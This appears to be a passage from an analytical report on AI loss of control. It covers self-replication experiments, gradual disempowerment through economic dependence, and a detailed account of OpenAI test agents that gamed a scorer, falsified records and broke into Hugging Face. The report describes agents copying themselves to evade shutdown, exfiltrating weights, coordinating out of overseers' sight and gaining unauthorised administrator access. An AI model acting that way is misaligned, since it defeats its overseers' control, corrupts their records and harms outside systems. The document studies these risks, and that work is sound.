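The researchers tested the full sequence with GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. It had to spread a model with 8 billion parameters across eight machines on an isolated network. It reached all eight in four of five runs and seven in the other. Like Claude in the Palisade experiment, GLM-5.2 was spreading a different model. The researchers also simplified the tests by removing some security steps, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), a Reuters report.

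Models with up to 30 billion parameters can already do many of the steps, but they make mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman expect such models to match GLM-5.2's performance by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at the historical rate. They predict that the resulting population would double only every few days but would be hard to shut down because it would have no central machine to switch off. According to ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026), Anthropic recommends making devices harder to break into while also preparing for a world in which such replicators "are here to stay". This second recommendation is based on how such a population would be built, not on a failed attempt to remove one.

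### Where the improvement came from

In each of these experiments, some agents changed their plans. Pan and colleagues gave some agents a second machine with missing software, a restricted network connection or too little disk space, and agents worked around each problem. In the Palisade experiment, some agents, without anyone suggesting it, downloaded Qwen's weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the machine they were on. The Toronto prototype used published security warnings to exploit three flaws that became public only after its model's training data ended.

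An ordinary worm carries a fixed set of attacks, so patching the flaws it uses stops it from spreading. If an agent can read about new flaws and look for other ways in, each patch closes only one route. Defenders then have to install patches faster than agents can turn announcements of new flaws into attacks, and many organisations take months to install them.

There is much less evidence for adaptation along a lineage. In Anthropic's tests, the success rate for getting a model running rose from 45% to as much as 84% when each generation passed its troubleshooting notes to the next, according to 华尔街见闻. This supports Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's point that AI systems, unlike plants, could inherit what their predecessors learned. But this is inheritance without selection, which would require copies with better notes to outlast those with worse ones.

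*Personality Self-Replicators* warns that evolutionary dynamics could make the threat from spreading agents escalate quickly. The experiments so far can neither confirm nor refute this, because nobody was removing the copies, and without removal there is no selection for copies that are better at evading it. The Palisade copies did differ in how they were set up and started, which Air and colleagues expect to make detection harder. It is unknown whether later copies would inherit such differences or survive longer because of them.

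People made by far the largest improvements in these experiments. Claude's success rate in the Palisade test rose from 6% with the model Anthropic released in May 2025 to 81% with the one released in February 2026. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B never produced a working copy in 25 attempts, while its successor, with the same number of parameters, did so in 13% of runs. Guan and colleagues attribute much of their prototype's success to the program around the model, which supplied technical knowledge that small models lack.

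A population that nobody maintains would therefore miss most of this improvement, unless its agents can switch to a newer model. OpenClaw agents, which are little more than text files, could do that fairly easily. An agent that carries its own weights would have to find and install a better model, but the Palisade and Anthropic tests suggest that agents are already good at installing another model.

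### Evidence on resisting shutdown

Air and colleagues distinguish between whether an AI system can replicate (capability) and whether it would try to (propensity). Most of the evidence is about capability, including some results that seem to be about propensity.

In one of the Fudan scenarios, agents avoided being shut down, as Pan and colleagues had instructed them to. In the earlier study, according to a reader's notes on *Frontier AI Systems Have Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line*, the researchers had also added code that detected an incoming shutdown signal. The agent then copied itself before the original stopped, and the copy had the same code. This shows how replication and shutdown avoidance can reinforce each other, because every attempt to stop a copy triggers more copying, but it provides little evidence about whether an agent would avoid shutdown without being told to.

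Another Fudan scenario comes closer to the standard loss-of-control scenario. An agent working on an unrelated task found a notice that it would be shut down. In some trials it copied itself to another machine to keep pursuing its long-term goal, although nobody had told it to replicate. This is deliberate resistance, but the researchers had planted the notice, and a machine the agent could copy itself to was already available.

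Others have found similar behaviour in staged settings. Air and colleagues cite an experiment on Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in 2024. After training on documents about plans to retrain it to comply with harmful requests, the model tried to copy out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* mentions an older version of ChatGPT that tried to copy itself to another drive after learning that it would be shut down. But according to Air and colleagues, AISI saw no spontaneous attempts in its tests, even as its measure of replication ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. So far, models seem rarely to resist deliberately unless a situation strongly invites it. Air and colleagues suspect this could change as developers train models to pursue longer-term goals.

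Resistance as a by-product may be the more common problem. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes an experiment in which Anthropic ran three instances of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine. All three had to convert a shared program from Python into another programming language, but their objectives conflicted. They ended up attacking one another with malware that copied itself but not the model's weights. Anthropic designed the experiment to mirror behaviour it had observed among agents that customers were using.

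These agents were competing over a piece of work, and no person was trying to shut them down. An administrator cleaning up afterwards would still face self-copying programs spread over several machines, much as if an agent had set out to survive. The two cases differ in how they could be prevented. Giving the three agents compatible tasks would probably have avoided the conflict, but better task descriptions would not stop an agent that conceals its aims.

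None of the experiments included people who wanted the AI system to stay. A laboratory can delete its copies without disrupting customers or payroll, so the experiments did not test how people might resist a system's removal.

### Whether the targets were too easy

Security specialists raised several objections to the Palisade study. One told Futurism that the researchers had planted the flaws for the agents to find. Another, named Watkins, said in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* that copying a large model is nothing like copying a small worm, and that a system as powerful as Anthropic's Claude Mythos currently needs too many resources to replicate itself. Specialists also expect that moving hundreds of gigabytes through a monitored company network would attract attention. They are more worried about human attackers who use AI.

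Air and colleagues concede much of this, noting that real web applications rarely leave login details where the experiment's targets did and that real companies have firewalls and monitoring. They think the biggest obstacle outside a laboratory is probably finding servers that have suitable processors and that current open-weight models can break into. But they reply that their main contribution concerns what happens after a break-in, and that hacking ability is improving independently.

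Events have mostly supported that reply. In September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that Zhipu AI's latest open-weight model can build complete, working attacks on its own. In simulated tests, simple techniques got around its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. An attacker can now download a model capable of running a spreading agent against harder targets than Palisade's.

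The objection about size has held up better for the strongest models than for small ones. The larger Qwen model takes up about 119 gigabytes, and each replication took Air and colleagues 30 to 60 minutes. They compare this with the median of 10 days that companies take to detect an intruder. An agent could make 240 hour-long attempts in that time. But the 10-day figure comes from a 2024 report on real intrusions, most of which presumably did not involve moving 119 gigabytes at once. Television boxes like those in Anthropic's work may offer another way around the objection, since few households monitor their network traffic, but a model running on them would be weaker and extremely slow.

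The lack of defenders after the break-in is a more serious gap than the easy break-ins. The Toronto network was a worst case, in which every machine could reach every other. Guan and colleagues write that even basic divisions within the network would substantially limit the spread, and that their prototype leaves recognisable traces. A useful next experiment would put a response team on such a network and count how many copies it removes per day.

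### Cases outside the laboratory

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly documented case of an AI system copying its own weights onto other people's machines outside a laboratory. The Toronto team has never run its prototype outside its isolated network, and Zhou and Freeman wrote in October about something that might soon become possible. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July worked together but did not replicate. Spore.fun's agents create successors, but within a project that people set up for this purpose.

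Small failures could easily go unrecorded. If somebody released an agent that made three copies and then got stuck, the owners of the machines might delete the unfamiliar program without ever learning what it was. A large population of copies would be harder to miss, because running a model takes a lot of computing power.

A person will probably start the first case, if one occurs. Air and colleagues treat deliberate release by people as a separate threat from an AI system that replicates on its own initiative, which they think faces additional barriers. A leading company's model would first have to get its weights out of the company and then find enough hardware to run on. Criminals and governments already have reasons to release self-spreading software, and the models and programs they would need are free to download. Such a release would skip the early steps of the escape scenario and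 start with the agent setting up copies.

Some companies have given autonomous replication less weight in their safety rules even as the measured ability has grown. Anthropic's policy originally made it a trigger for stricter safeguards, but the 2026 version no longer lists it as a threshold, according to Air and colleagues. OpenAI moved autonomous replication from its tracked abilities to a research category, so it no longer affects whether a model can be released. Keeping it as a trigger would have given the companies a reason to withhold or guard their own hosted models, but would not have stopped anyone from downloading Qwen.

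## AI systems that stay because people depend on them

Nobody relied on the agents in these experiments, so the researchers could delete them at any time. In Case C, the banks license the same AI system. Each bank could switch off its own copy just as easily, but a bank that did so alone would be worse off.

### How the cost of switching off rises

Suppose a bank buys an AI system to assess loan applications. The system is cheaper and faster than the bank's loan officers, and rival banks are buying it too. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that competition will push firms to hand over more decisions, because those that insist on close human oversight will fall behind. At this stage, the bank can still easily switch the system off, because its loan officers still work there and could quickly take over again.

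Over the next few years some of the officers retire, the bank doesn't replace them, and fewer people learn the job. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment. Firms and workers stop investing in a skill once they expect AI to do the work, so the skill can start to disappear before the AI is good enough to replace it.

Meanwhile, the bank connects its pricing software, fraud checks and reports to the system's output, so removing the system would mean rewriting all of these. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, points out that such lock-in often comes less from technical superiority than from coordination, sunk costs and organisational routines. One of Jedlička's examples is the width of railway tracks. Britain set a standard width by law in 1846, but the law did not remove existing tracks, and the Great Western Railway ran trains on its wider ones until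 1892.

An AI system can become much harder to switch off as people come to depend on it, even if the system itself has not improved. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes this process across a whole economy. In the first stage, self-reinforcing dependence, AI-managed operations set a pace that people can't match, so firms need more AI to keep up. In the later stage, irreversible entanglement, essential infrastructure and markets can't be separated from AI without risking collapse, and people have lost the skills to take over. Armed forces face similar pressure, since a force without AI would be outmatched.

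Hendrycks and colleagues compare dependence on AI to dependence on power grids, which nobody can shut off without immense harm. But grid operators deliberately cut off districts to prevent a wider blackout, and hospitals keep backup generators. So people can depend heavily on a system and still have a fair amount of control over it. The word "irreversible" is also too strong for the argument, because they describe a plausible sequence without measuring how far along it any industry is. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) is more cautious, noting that independent fallback systems, retained expertise and tested transition procedures all make an interruption less harmful. For example, a bank could retain expertise by having a few loan officers assess every fiftieth application by hand.

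### How fast lost skills could return

*The enrichment paradox* (2026) presents a mathematical model of skill loss. Its two main quantities are human capability, H, and the share of tasks people delegate to AI, D, both between 0 and 1. People learn from the tasks they still do and build on what they already know, so the learning term contains H × (1 − D). The more they delegate, the faster they forget. Delegation grows when the AI's capability, K, exceeds H, and grows faster if other people are delegating too.

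If the AI is worse than a fully skilled person (K below 1), a fully skilled workforce that delegates nothing is stable. Once K exceeds 1, even a little delegation tends to grow. If human skill, H, falls to zero, removing the AI does not restore the skill, because the learning term is also zero.

This is the sense in which the model makes dependence irreversible. But in the same model, capability grows back from any remainder above zero once people do the work themselves again, so for most real cases it predicts a delay. Suppose people relearn along the usual S-shaped (logistic) curve, at a made-up rate of 1 per year. The time needed to get back to half of full capability is then ln((1 − H)/H) years:

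| Capability left when the AI is removed | Time to reach half of full capability |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 years |
| 1% | 4.6 years |
| 0.1% | 6.9 years |

This calculation leaves out that a bank could shorten the wait by hiring people who learned the job elsewhere. That wouldn't work if every bank had let its loan officers go.

### Why a working switch goes unused

The following invented numbers show how banks can get stuck. Suppose 1,000 banks each run a copy of the system, which saves each bank $8 million a year. Because all the copies misjudge the same kinds of loan, they also make a banking crisis more likely. With all 1,000 copies running, this risk costs each bank an average of $12 million a year. Each copy therefore costs every bank $12,000 a year. The table shows one bank's yearly gain or loss compared with a world in which no bank uses the system.

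| | The other 999 banks keep the system | The other 999 banks switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| This bank keeps it | −$4 million | +$7.988 million |
| This bank switches it off | −$11.988 million | 0 |

The bank is $7.988 million better off keeping the system, whatever the others do. Every bank reasons this way, so each ends up $4 million a year worse off than if they all switched off together. A smaller group of at least 667 banks could also gain by switching off together, but each member would gain more by keeping the system while the others switched off.

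A fine of $8 million a year for using the system would solve the problem. Without a regulator, the banks might solve it by agreeing to switch off. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a forum post criticising Kulveit and colleagues' paper, points out that competitors usually face this kind of choice repeatedly, which allows stable cooperation. Suppose the banks agree to switch off, and all of them will switch back on permanently if they catch anyone cheating. For a bank that values next year's dollar at 90 cents today, cheating is unprofitable if the others discover it within three years, but profitable if they take four.

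That sounds promising, but competitors can't easily see the software on a bank's own machines. The threat isn't very believable either, since one cheating bank costs each of the others only $12,000 a year, while carrying it out would cost them $4 million. The forum post is about a few heads of government and AI companies, for whom both problems would be smaller.

The banks' problem gets worse over time. Suppose that after ten years without loan officers, doing without the system costs a bank $15 million a year instead of $8 million. Switching off together would save each bank $12 million a year but cost it $15 million, so no bank would want to do it, even with a perfectly enforced agreement. Yet every bank is still $4 million a year worse off than if none had adopted the system.

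### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues extend this reasoning from firms to civilisation. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well both because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people to function. Pay for labour makes up around 60% of US economic output, and consumer spending around 70%, so an economy that neglected people would soon run short of workers and customers. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate.

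If AI does most of this work, the first reason weakens and the second disappears. Kulveit and colleagues cite states that rely on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them. They also distinguish relative disempowerment, where people may be rich but decide little, from absolute disempowerment, where they struggle to meet basic needs. People as a whole could lose influence even if no AI system sought power and each did exactly what its owner asked.

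People might try to use one part of society to correct another, for example by having the state tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this only moves the problem, because citizens would then depend on a state that no longer needed them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) adds a likely earlier stage, in which people compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. If such teams are more efficient but their output reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from what people want even while humans still do part of it.

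*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that the convincing versions of this story either rely on misaligned AI, which does not pursue what people want, or end with a few humans holding most of the power. If AI systems do what their human owners want, the income they produce goes to those owners. The leaders of a few states and companies would also have truthful AI advisers to warn them before they lost power. Most people might then be disempowered, but not everyone.

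This is a strong objection to the claim that all humans would lose out. One answer is that an institution's AI might serve the institution rather than the person nominally in charge. A company's system could keep maximising revenue while the chief executive approves decisions that nobody at the company could have made or checked. The post itself acknowledges that somewhat misaligned AI that doesn't seek power could produce a distinct version of the threat, one that deserves some consideration.

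The post also suggests waiting, since a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and better AI to help them solve it. In the bank example, though, waiting turns a bargain everybody would accept into one nobody wants. Whether to wait depends on whether people learn to cope with the problem faster than leaving gets harder.

Jedlička objects that people in these scenarios hardly fight back. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and more recently American screenwriters struck for rules on the use of AI. Jedlička expects such resistance, and differences between countries, to interrupt or reverse the trend, but also predicts that people whose livelihoods depend on AI will organise to defend it. Sobolik describes a mild example in a Hudson Institute commentary: more than 200 companies defended open-weight models in an open letter while the US government was considering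 action against Chinese ones.

Case C can hold even if parts of this argument are false. For example, a thousand banks can be collectively unable to give up a system while humanity as a whole remains firmly in charge.

### American companies and Chinese models

Firms' own estimates of what it would take to replace a model are better evidence than scenarios. Some of these estimates appeared in November 2026, when the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The committees had obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool.

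The report received attention for its warning about how hard these models would be to remove. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, put the time and cost at several years and billions of dollars. In the report's foreword, those figures describe a general pattern based on telecoms equipment from the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE, which Congress funded a $5 billion programme to replace. For AI models specifically, the committee chairmen write that replacement "can take months of work".

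DoorDash's answers suggest that replacing a model may rarely take even months. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), a news agency report, the company had deployed 25 families of Chinese models and spent at least $5,000 on each. It estimated that replacing one model, embedded in a larger system, would take six months, but it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. Airbnb relies on customised Qwen models at a larger scale. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. These numbers show heavy use, but not how long a replacement would take.

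The chairmen's better argument is that models are hard to trace, because companies can rename a downloaded model and build it into another product. Anysphere built its flagship Composer 2 model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and this became public only after an independent developer identified the underlying model. Customers who don't know that they depend on a model can't plan to replace it. The committees therefore propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. Case C assumes that everyone knows where the copies are, which might require such a list.

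A supplier cannot take back open weights that users already have, but it can change the terms for newer versions. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

### Sudden stops and quick replacements

The best-known example of reliance on a single supplier comes from ordinary software. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, according to Microsoft's estimate. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but they included computers at airlines, banks and hospitals. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 78 minutes, but many of the machines had to be repaired by hand, and recovery took until the end of the month. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, had direct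 losses of $5.4 billion.

Because this stop was unplanned, it is better evidence about the cost of an emergency shutdown than about an orderly withdrawal. The customers' later behaviour is more relevant to Case C. Even after such an expensive failure, CrowdStrike reported that autumn that it was still keeping about 97% of its recurring revenue from existing customers. Many had contracts to honour, and many may have thought the product worth the risk.

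Users have mostly coped better with losing AI models. During the June suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, they could use Anthropic's other models. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, people who had grown attached to it protested, and the company restored it for paying users within days. This delayed its permanent retirement from ChatGPT by about half a year, to February 2026.

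All these users could move to another AI model, often a better one, so their cases show that dependence on a particular model is usually weak. We can learn little from them about dependence on having AI do the work at all. DoorDash could replace a Chinese model within an estimated six months because it could install a different one. Giving the work back to people would presumably take much longer. Withdrawing the system in Case C could be easy if only that system is faulty and a sound competitor exists, but it would be much harder if every available system shared the fault or if the banks wanted to stop relying on AI for lending.

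### Whether dependence is a loss of control or a choice

Keeping an AI system that people depend on can be seen as a choice. People also depend on antibiotics and running water and would not give them up, but few would say that they have lost control to them. Each bank adopted the system because it helped, and renews the licence for the same reason. If the bank understands the consequences of leaving and decides to stay, it is exercising control over its business. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) takes a similar view of individuals. Instead of maximal independence, it proposes "governable dependence", which people can observe and which preserves the skills they still need for their roles. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* goes further. It argues that if an AI system is aligned and more competent than people, refusing to hand over decisions could be a grave mistake, because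 handing them over would get people more of what they want.

On the other hand, the banks in the example chose one licence at a time, without choosing the overall result. They ended up $4 million a year worse off, and no single bank could improve matters. The borrowers and taxpayers who would suffer in a banking crisis had no say. Hendrycks and colleagues count this kind of dependence as a structural loss of control, and Gruetzemacher's accidental category could also include it. Chin and colleagues warn that being unable to reset an operational goal can cause failures at higher levels. For example, a bank that can no longer assess loans without the system may be unable to change its lending policy if the system handles the new policy badly.

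*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* proposes a test that both sides could accept, which is whether people can reverse the delegation in practice, whatever rights they have on paper. By this test, DoorDash's use of most of its Chinese models is a choice. The banks lose collective control once they would all prefer to stop but can't arrange it.

The later stage, when stopping would cost $15 million and no bank wants to stop, is the hardest to classify. It seems more sensible to say that the banks lost control earlier and have since adjusted to the loss than to say that nothing is wrong because they are all now doing what they prefer. They prefer the system because the alternative has decayed. This reasoning would not apply to a bank that had kept its alternative in working order and still preferred the system.

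Telling these situations apart requires knowing the consequences of no longer using the system, and a bank that has never tried may not know them. A regulator could have banks run without the system for a few days each year, starting with a small share of their loans, and record what goes wrong.

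## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident as a test case

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. No customer depended on these agents. The incident is a real example of Case B, in which a group of hosted agents acts outside its permissions.

### What the agents did

OpenAI tested how well its models could attack software using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must exploit that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called the flag. OpenAI explains in its technical report that it left out some of the safeguards it uses in its products because it wanted to see the most the models could do. The agents were not supposed to have internet access, and each was meant to work alone in an isolated virtual computer.

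*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model. OpenAI had trained this model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and never intended to release it. The other 5% or so ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

Many of the tasks were probably impossible. There were 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another were among them. Agents stuck on such tasks often looked for ways to cheat. On the evening of 8 July, one of them left a request for help on an internal service that supplied the agents with software. Others found the request and replied. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the service as a message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages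 and files.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. Much of their later work was meant to fool this check. About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how the scorer worked. In fact, OpenAI's scorer did not check how flags were obtained, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

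Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure. They downloaded four private code repositories, along with credentials and a limited amount of internal data. Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents suddenly stopped, including those coordinating the attack. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process killed them, but don't know what it was. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

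The activity had begun two months earlier, and OpenAI had several chances to stop it:

| Date | What agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left notes for one another during training and reached the internet | An OpenAI team saw some of this late in the month |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the software service | OpenAI's responders traced an alert to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that stopping it was not required |
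| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and restarted the tests |
| 8–10 July | Set up new message boards and regained internet access | No recorded response |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face shut them out |
| 16–17 July | Continued to attack OpenAI's internal systems | Hugging Face announced the break-in, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
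| 19–21 July | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led OpenAI to stop the tests, connect its agents to the break-in and announce this |
| 23–29 July | None reported | OpenAI shut down everything running on the research model's family and locked its weights, then found and stopped one more version |

### What the investigators could see

Two of the three outside investigators work for METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and the third is chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They spoke in some depth with nine researchers and received about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning the models wrote before acting. They estimate that the transcripts covered slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board during the attack week.

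OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions and to the period from 26 June to 13 July. The questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI responded, so most public information on those matters comes from OpenAI alone. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise.

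Wijk and colleagues took no payment, but they used about $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models. They also acknowledge that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their judgement calls while drafting.

The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse them, although agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. The model made errors, often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and might have misled the investigators without their noticing. Agents had also falsified part of the record of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts, though every case the investigators found was a small test.

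Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report omits the exact prompt. According to the investigators, however, the agents were told to use only the intended flaw and warned that other approaches would fail. This makes it hard to argue that the agents simply misunderstood the task.

### How well the escape scenario fits

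Of the escape scenario's five premises, the crossing of a boundary fits the incident best, but only partly. The agents got past the barriers between their virtual computers, then the barrier between OpenAI and the internet, then Hugging Face's own defences. Only their messages, commands and programs crossed these boundaries, while the model that produced them kept running on OpenAI's hardware. The model therefore did not escape, and even perfect security for its weights would not have protected Hugging Face.

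The scenario also assumes an identifiable system. This incident involved one developer and mostly one model, but the attacker was a changing group of agents with separate tasks. Some refused to take part, and some disrupted other agents' work and ignored requests to pause. The group grew because OpenAI launched more test agents on 10 and 11 July and many of them found the message board, not because any agent copied itself. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access, so stopping only the original model would have left that route open.

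Whether the agents worked against human control depends on what counts as doing so. They often reasoned about getting around automated security checks, but the investigators found only rare and weak signs of reasoning about hiding from people. The investigators also found at most six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and no agent did so.

There is little sign that the agents wanted to survive, and some evidence against it. Several took part in experiments that ended their own runs, because the results might help the others. One agreed to finish early even though it had a very large budget left. Some of these agents reasoned that they had already spoiled their chances of passing, so they may have thought they were giving up little. Others passed their notes to agents with more time left. The project could therefore outlast individual agents even if none tried to avoid shutdown.

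It is also hard to name a single moment when OpenAI lost control. Agents first reached the internet without permission in May, gained administrator access to an internal service in June and broke into another company in July. Any of these could reasonably count as that moment, depending on whose control is meant.

Finally, people did regain control, though OpenAI's first attempt failed. In early July, it repaired the software service but restarted the tests with much the same agents, which were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July. OpenAI had trained the research model while the earlier message board existed. Its later review found that training had reinforced this kind of unauthorised communication, so erasing the messages did not remove what the model had learned.

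### What the off switch was worth

OpenAI could have stopped all the agents at any time, but this ability did not protect Hugging Face. Forlini notes that OpenAI learned of the break-in only about a week after it happened. The sudden stop on 12 July probably weakened the attack more than any deliberate action by OpenAI, which did not yet know about it.

Lack of information was only part of the problem. The responders who investigated the 27 June alert already knew that agents were using the software service as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. Stopping the run would probably have done little more than delay a test. But the people with the power to stop it did not think the situation was serious enough to do so, and the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand what the message board meant.

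OpenAI stopped the active ExploitGym tests quickly once it understood what was happening, but finding everything else took longer. Responders disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. Shutting down the known workloads on that family of models took until 23 July, and another version turned up six days later. OpenAI is now building a tool to find and halt tests across the company, which suggests that its responders had no single way to stop them all.

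For the most severe alerts, the company now also expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule might have stopped the June run. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the company's current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, because the agents wrote quite openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI used lessons from this incident to improve its monitors, so they may be less effective at catching other kinds of misbehaviour.

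*Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public*, a forum post, calls it fortunate that the agents attacked an outside company, since otherwise nobody would know about the failures inside OpenAI. OpenAI would probably have discovered some of the problem anyway, because the alert on 19 July came from activity on its own systems. The claim is more convincing about the public, since OpenAI might not have published 37 pages about the problem if no outside company had been attacked.

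Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later said the model had been permanently deactivated, according to a reporter's notes quoted in thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2*. OpenAI's technical report describes moving the model's weights to restricted storage, which is containment rather than eradication.

### Four readings of the incident

In *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026), Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, says the agents did "exactly what they were trained to do" behind extremely lax security. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher on an OpenAI advisory council, calls the break-in negligence. OpenAI's own findings support much of this. In training, agents were rewarded after copying hidden answers or tampering with their surroundings, and they did such things more often as training went on. When OpenAI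 repeated the tests with the instructions and surrounding software of its public products, agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure.

"Exactly" is too strong, though. OpenAI had rewarded this behaviour unintentionally, and the agents often noted that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. The barriers were not all weak either, since getting past them required finding previously unknown flaws in other companies' software. More importantly, Misra's explanation doesn't settle whether control was lost. A developer can fail to control an AI system because the developer trained and secured it badly, and most definitions of loss of control do not require the system to have aims of its own.

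In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, Newport objects to describing the agents as plotting minds and prefers to call them "prompt loops", since each is a program that keeps querying a model. The reasoning a model writes out may not reflect how it arrived at its answer, and it may sound sinister because the model learned from science fiction. Newport wants companies to stop running such loops unsupervised and to be held strictly liable for the damage the loops cause.

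The doubt about written reasoning matters for claims about motive. The investigators' AI analysis relied heavily on what the agents had written when it found that 97 of 100 joined the attack at least partly to learn about the scorer. But the agents' actions also support the general picture. They kept working for days after they had the flags, which makes sense if they expected a further check, and some ended their runs after agreeing to do so for the group.

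Newport first described the swarm as a few programs dividing up their own work, but corrected this after reading the investigators' report. The agents were hundreds of separate loops that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. Newport still thinks their cooperation was somewhat predictable, because OpenAI had trained the model to cooperate. That is a fair criticism of OpenAI, but it also means a developer can create a cooperating group without intending to.

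The facts fit Ball's description of the agents as rogue but not sovereign. In Hyperdimensional, Ball adds that if all else had failed, somebody could have unplugged the computers holding the weights. But the agents apparently never tried to become sovereign, so the facts do not show how close they came. Ortutay quotes two experts who disagree about whether an agent could become sovereign. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute thinks an agent could arrange to run on a cloud provider's computers, where its developer could no longer switch it off. John Thickstun of Cornell University considers this unrealistic for the most capable models because few places have enough hardware to run them.

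Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, gives the most alarming reading, speaking only in a personal capacity. Cotra felt that the incident was more than halfway from the cheating models had shown six months earlier to a full AI takeover. The number of agents, their willingness to help one another and their attempts to falsify records support this view. But the estimate is a judgement rather than a measurement, and the agents' goal was to pass a test and they made little effort to deceive people.

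Cotra's main concern is a takeover that begins inside an AI company. Agents would run there secretly, disable the systems meant to detect them and recruit newer models, while the company kept supplying computers and giving the agents more of its work. Ball's reassurance would then be much weaker. People could still unplug the computers holding the weights, but those in charge might not know that they should, or might rely on the agents too much to do it.

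The evidence closest to this scenario is from 19 July, when agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI noticed the same day, so the agents did not come close to running there in secret. But the independent investigation stopped at 13 July, and the public account of the cluster access comes from OpenAI.

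## Whether containment is local or global

OpenAI could end the July incident because the agents' model ran only on its own computers. In Case A, copies of an open-weight agent run on rented and hijacked machines in many countries, and no single owner can stop them all. Thousands of people can each remove a few copies, and the outcome depends on whether those removals are together enough to contain the agent.

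### Local containment, global containment and eradication

Local containment means stopping a system from spreading or acting in one place, whatever it does elsewhere. The place can be a laptop, a company's network, a cloud provider's data centres or a country. Global containment means stopping it everywhere, but neither kind requires eradicating it.

The WannaCry worm of May 2017 was contained globally but not eradicated. The worm first tried to contact a certain web address and stopped if it got an answer. A British researcher registered the unregistered address for about $11, and within hours the worm had almost stopped spreading worldwide. Its files stayed on the machines it had already infected, and versions without the check soon appeared.

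Eradication within one country can be just as incomplete. A government that removes every copy from its territory may have new ones within a day if the agents are still running in a neighboring country.

### Points of control and their reach

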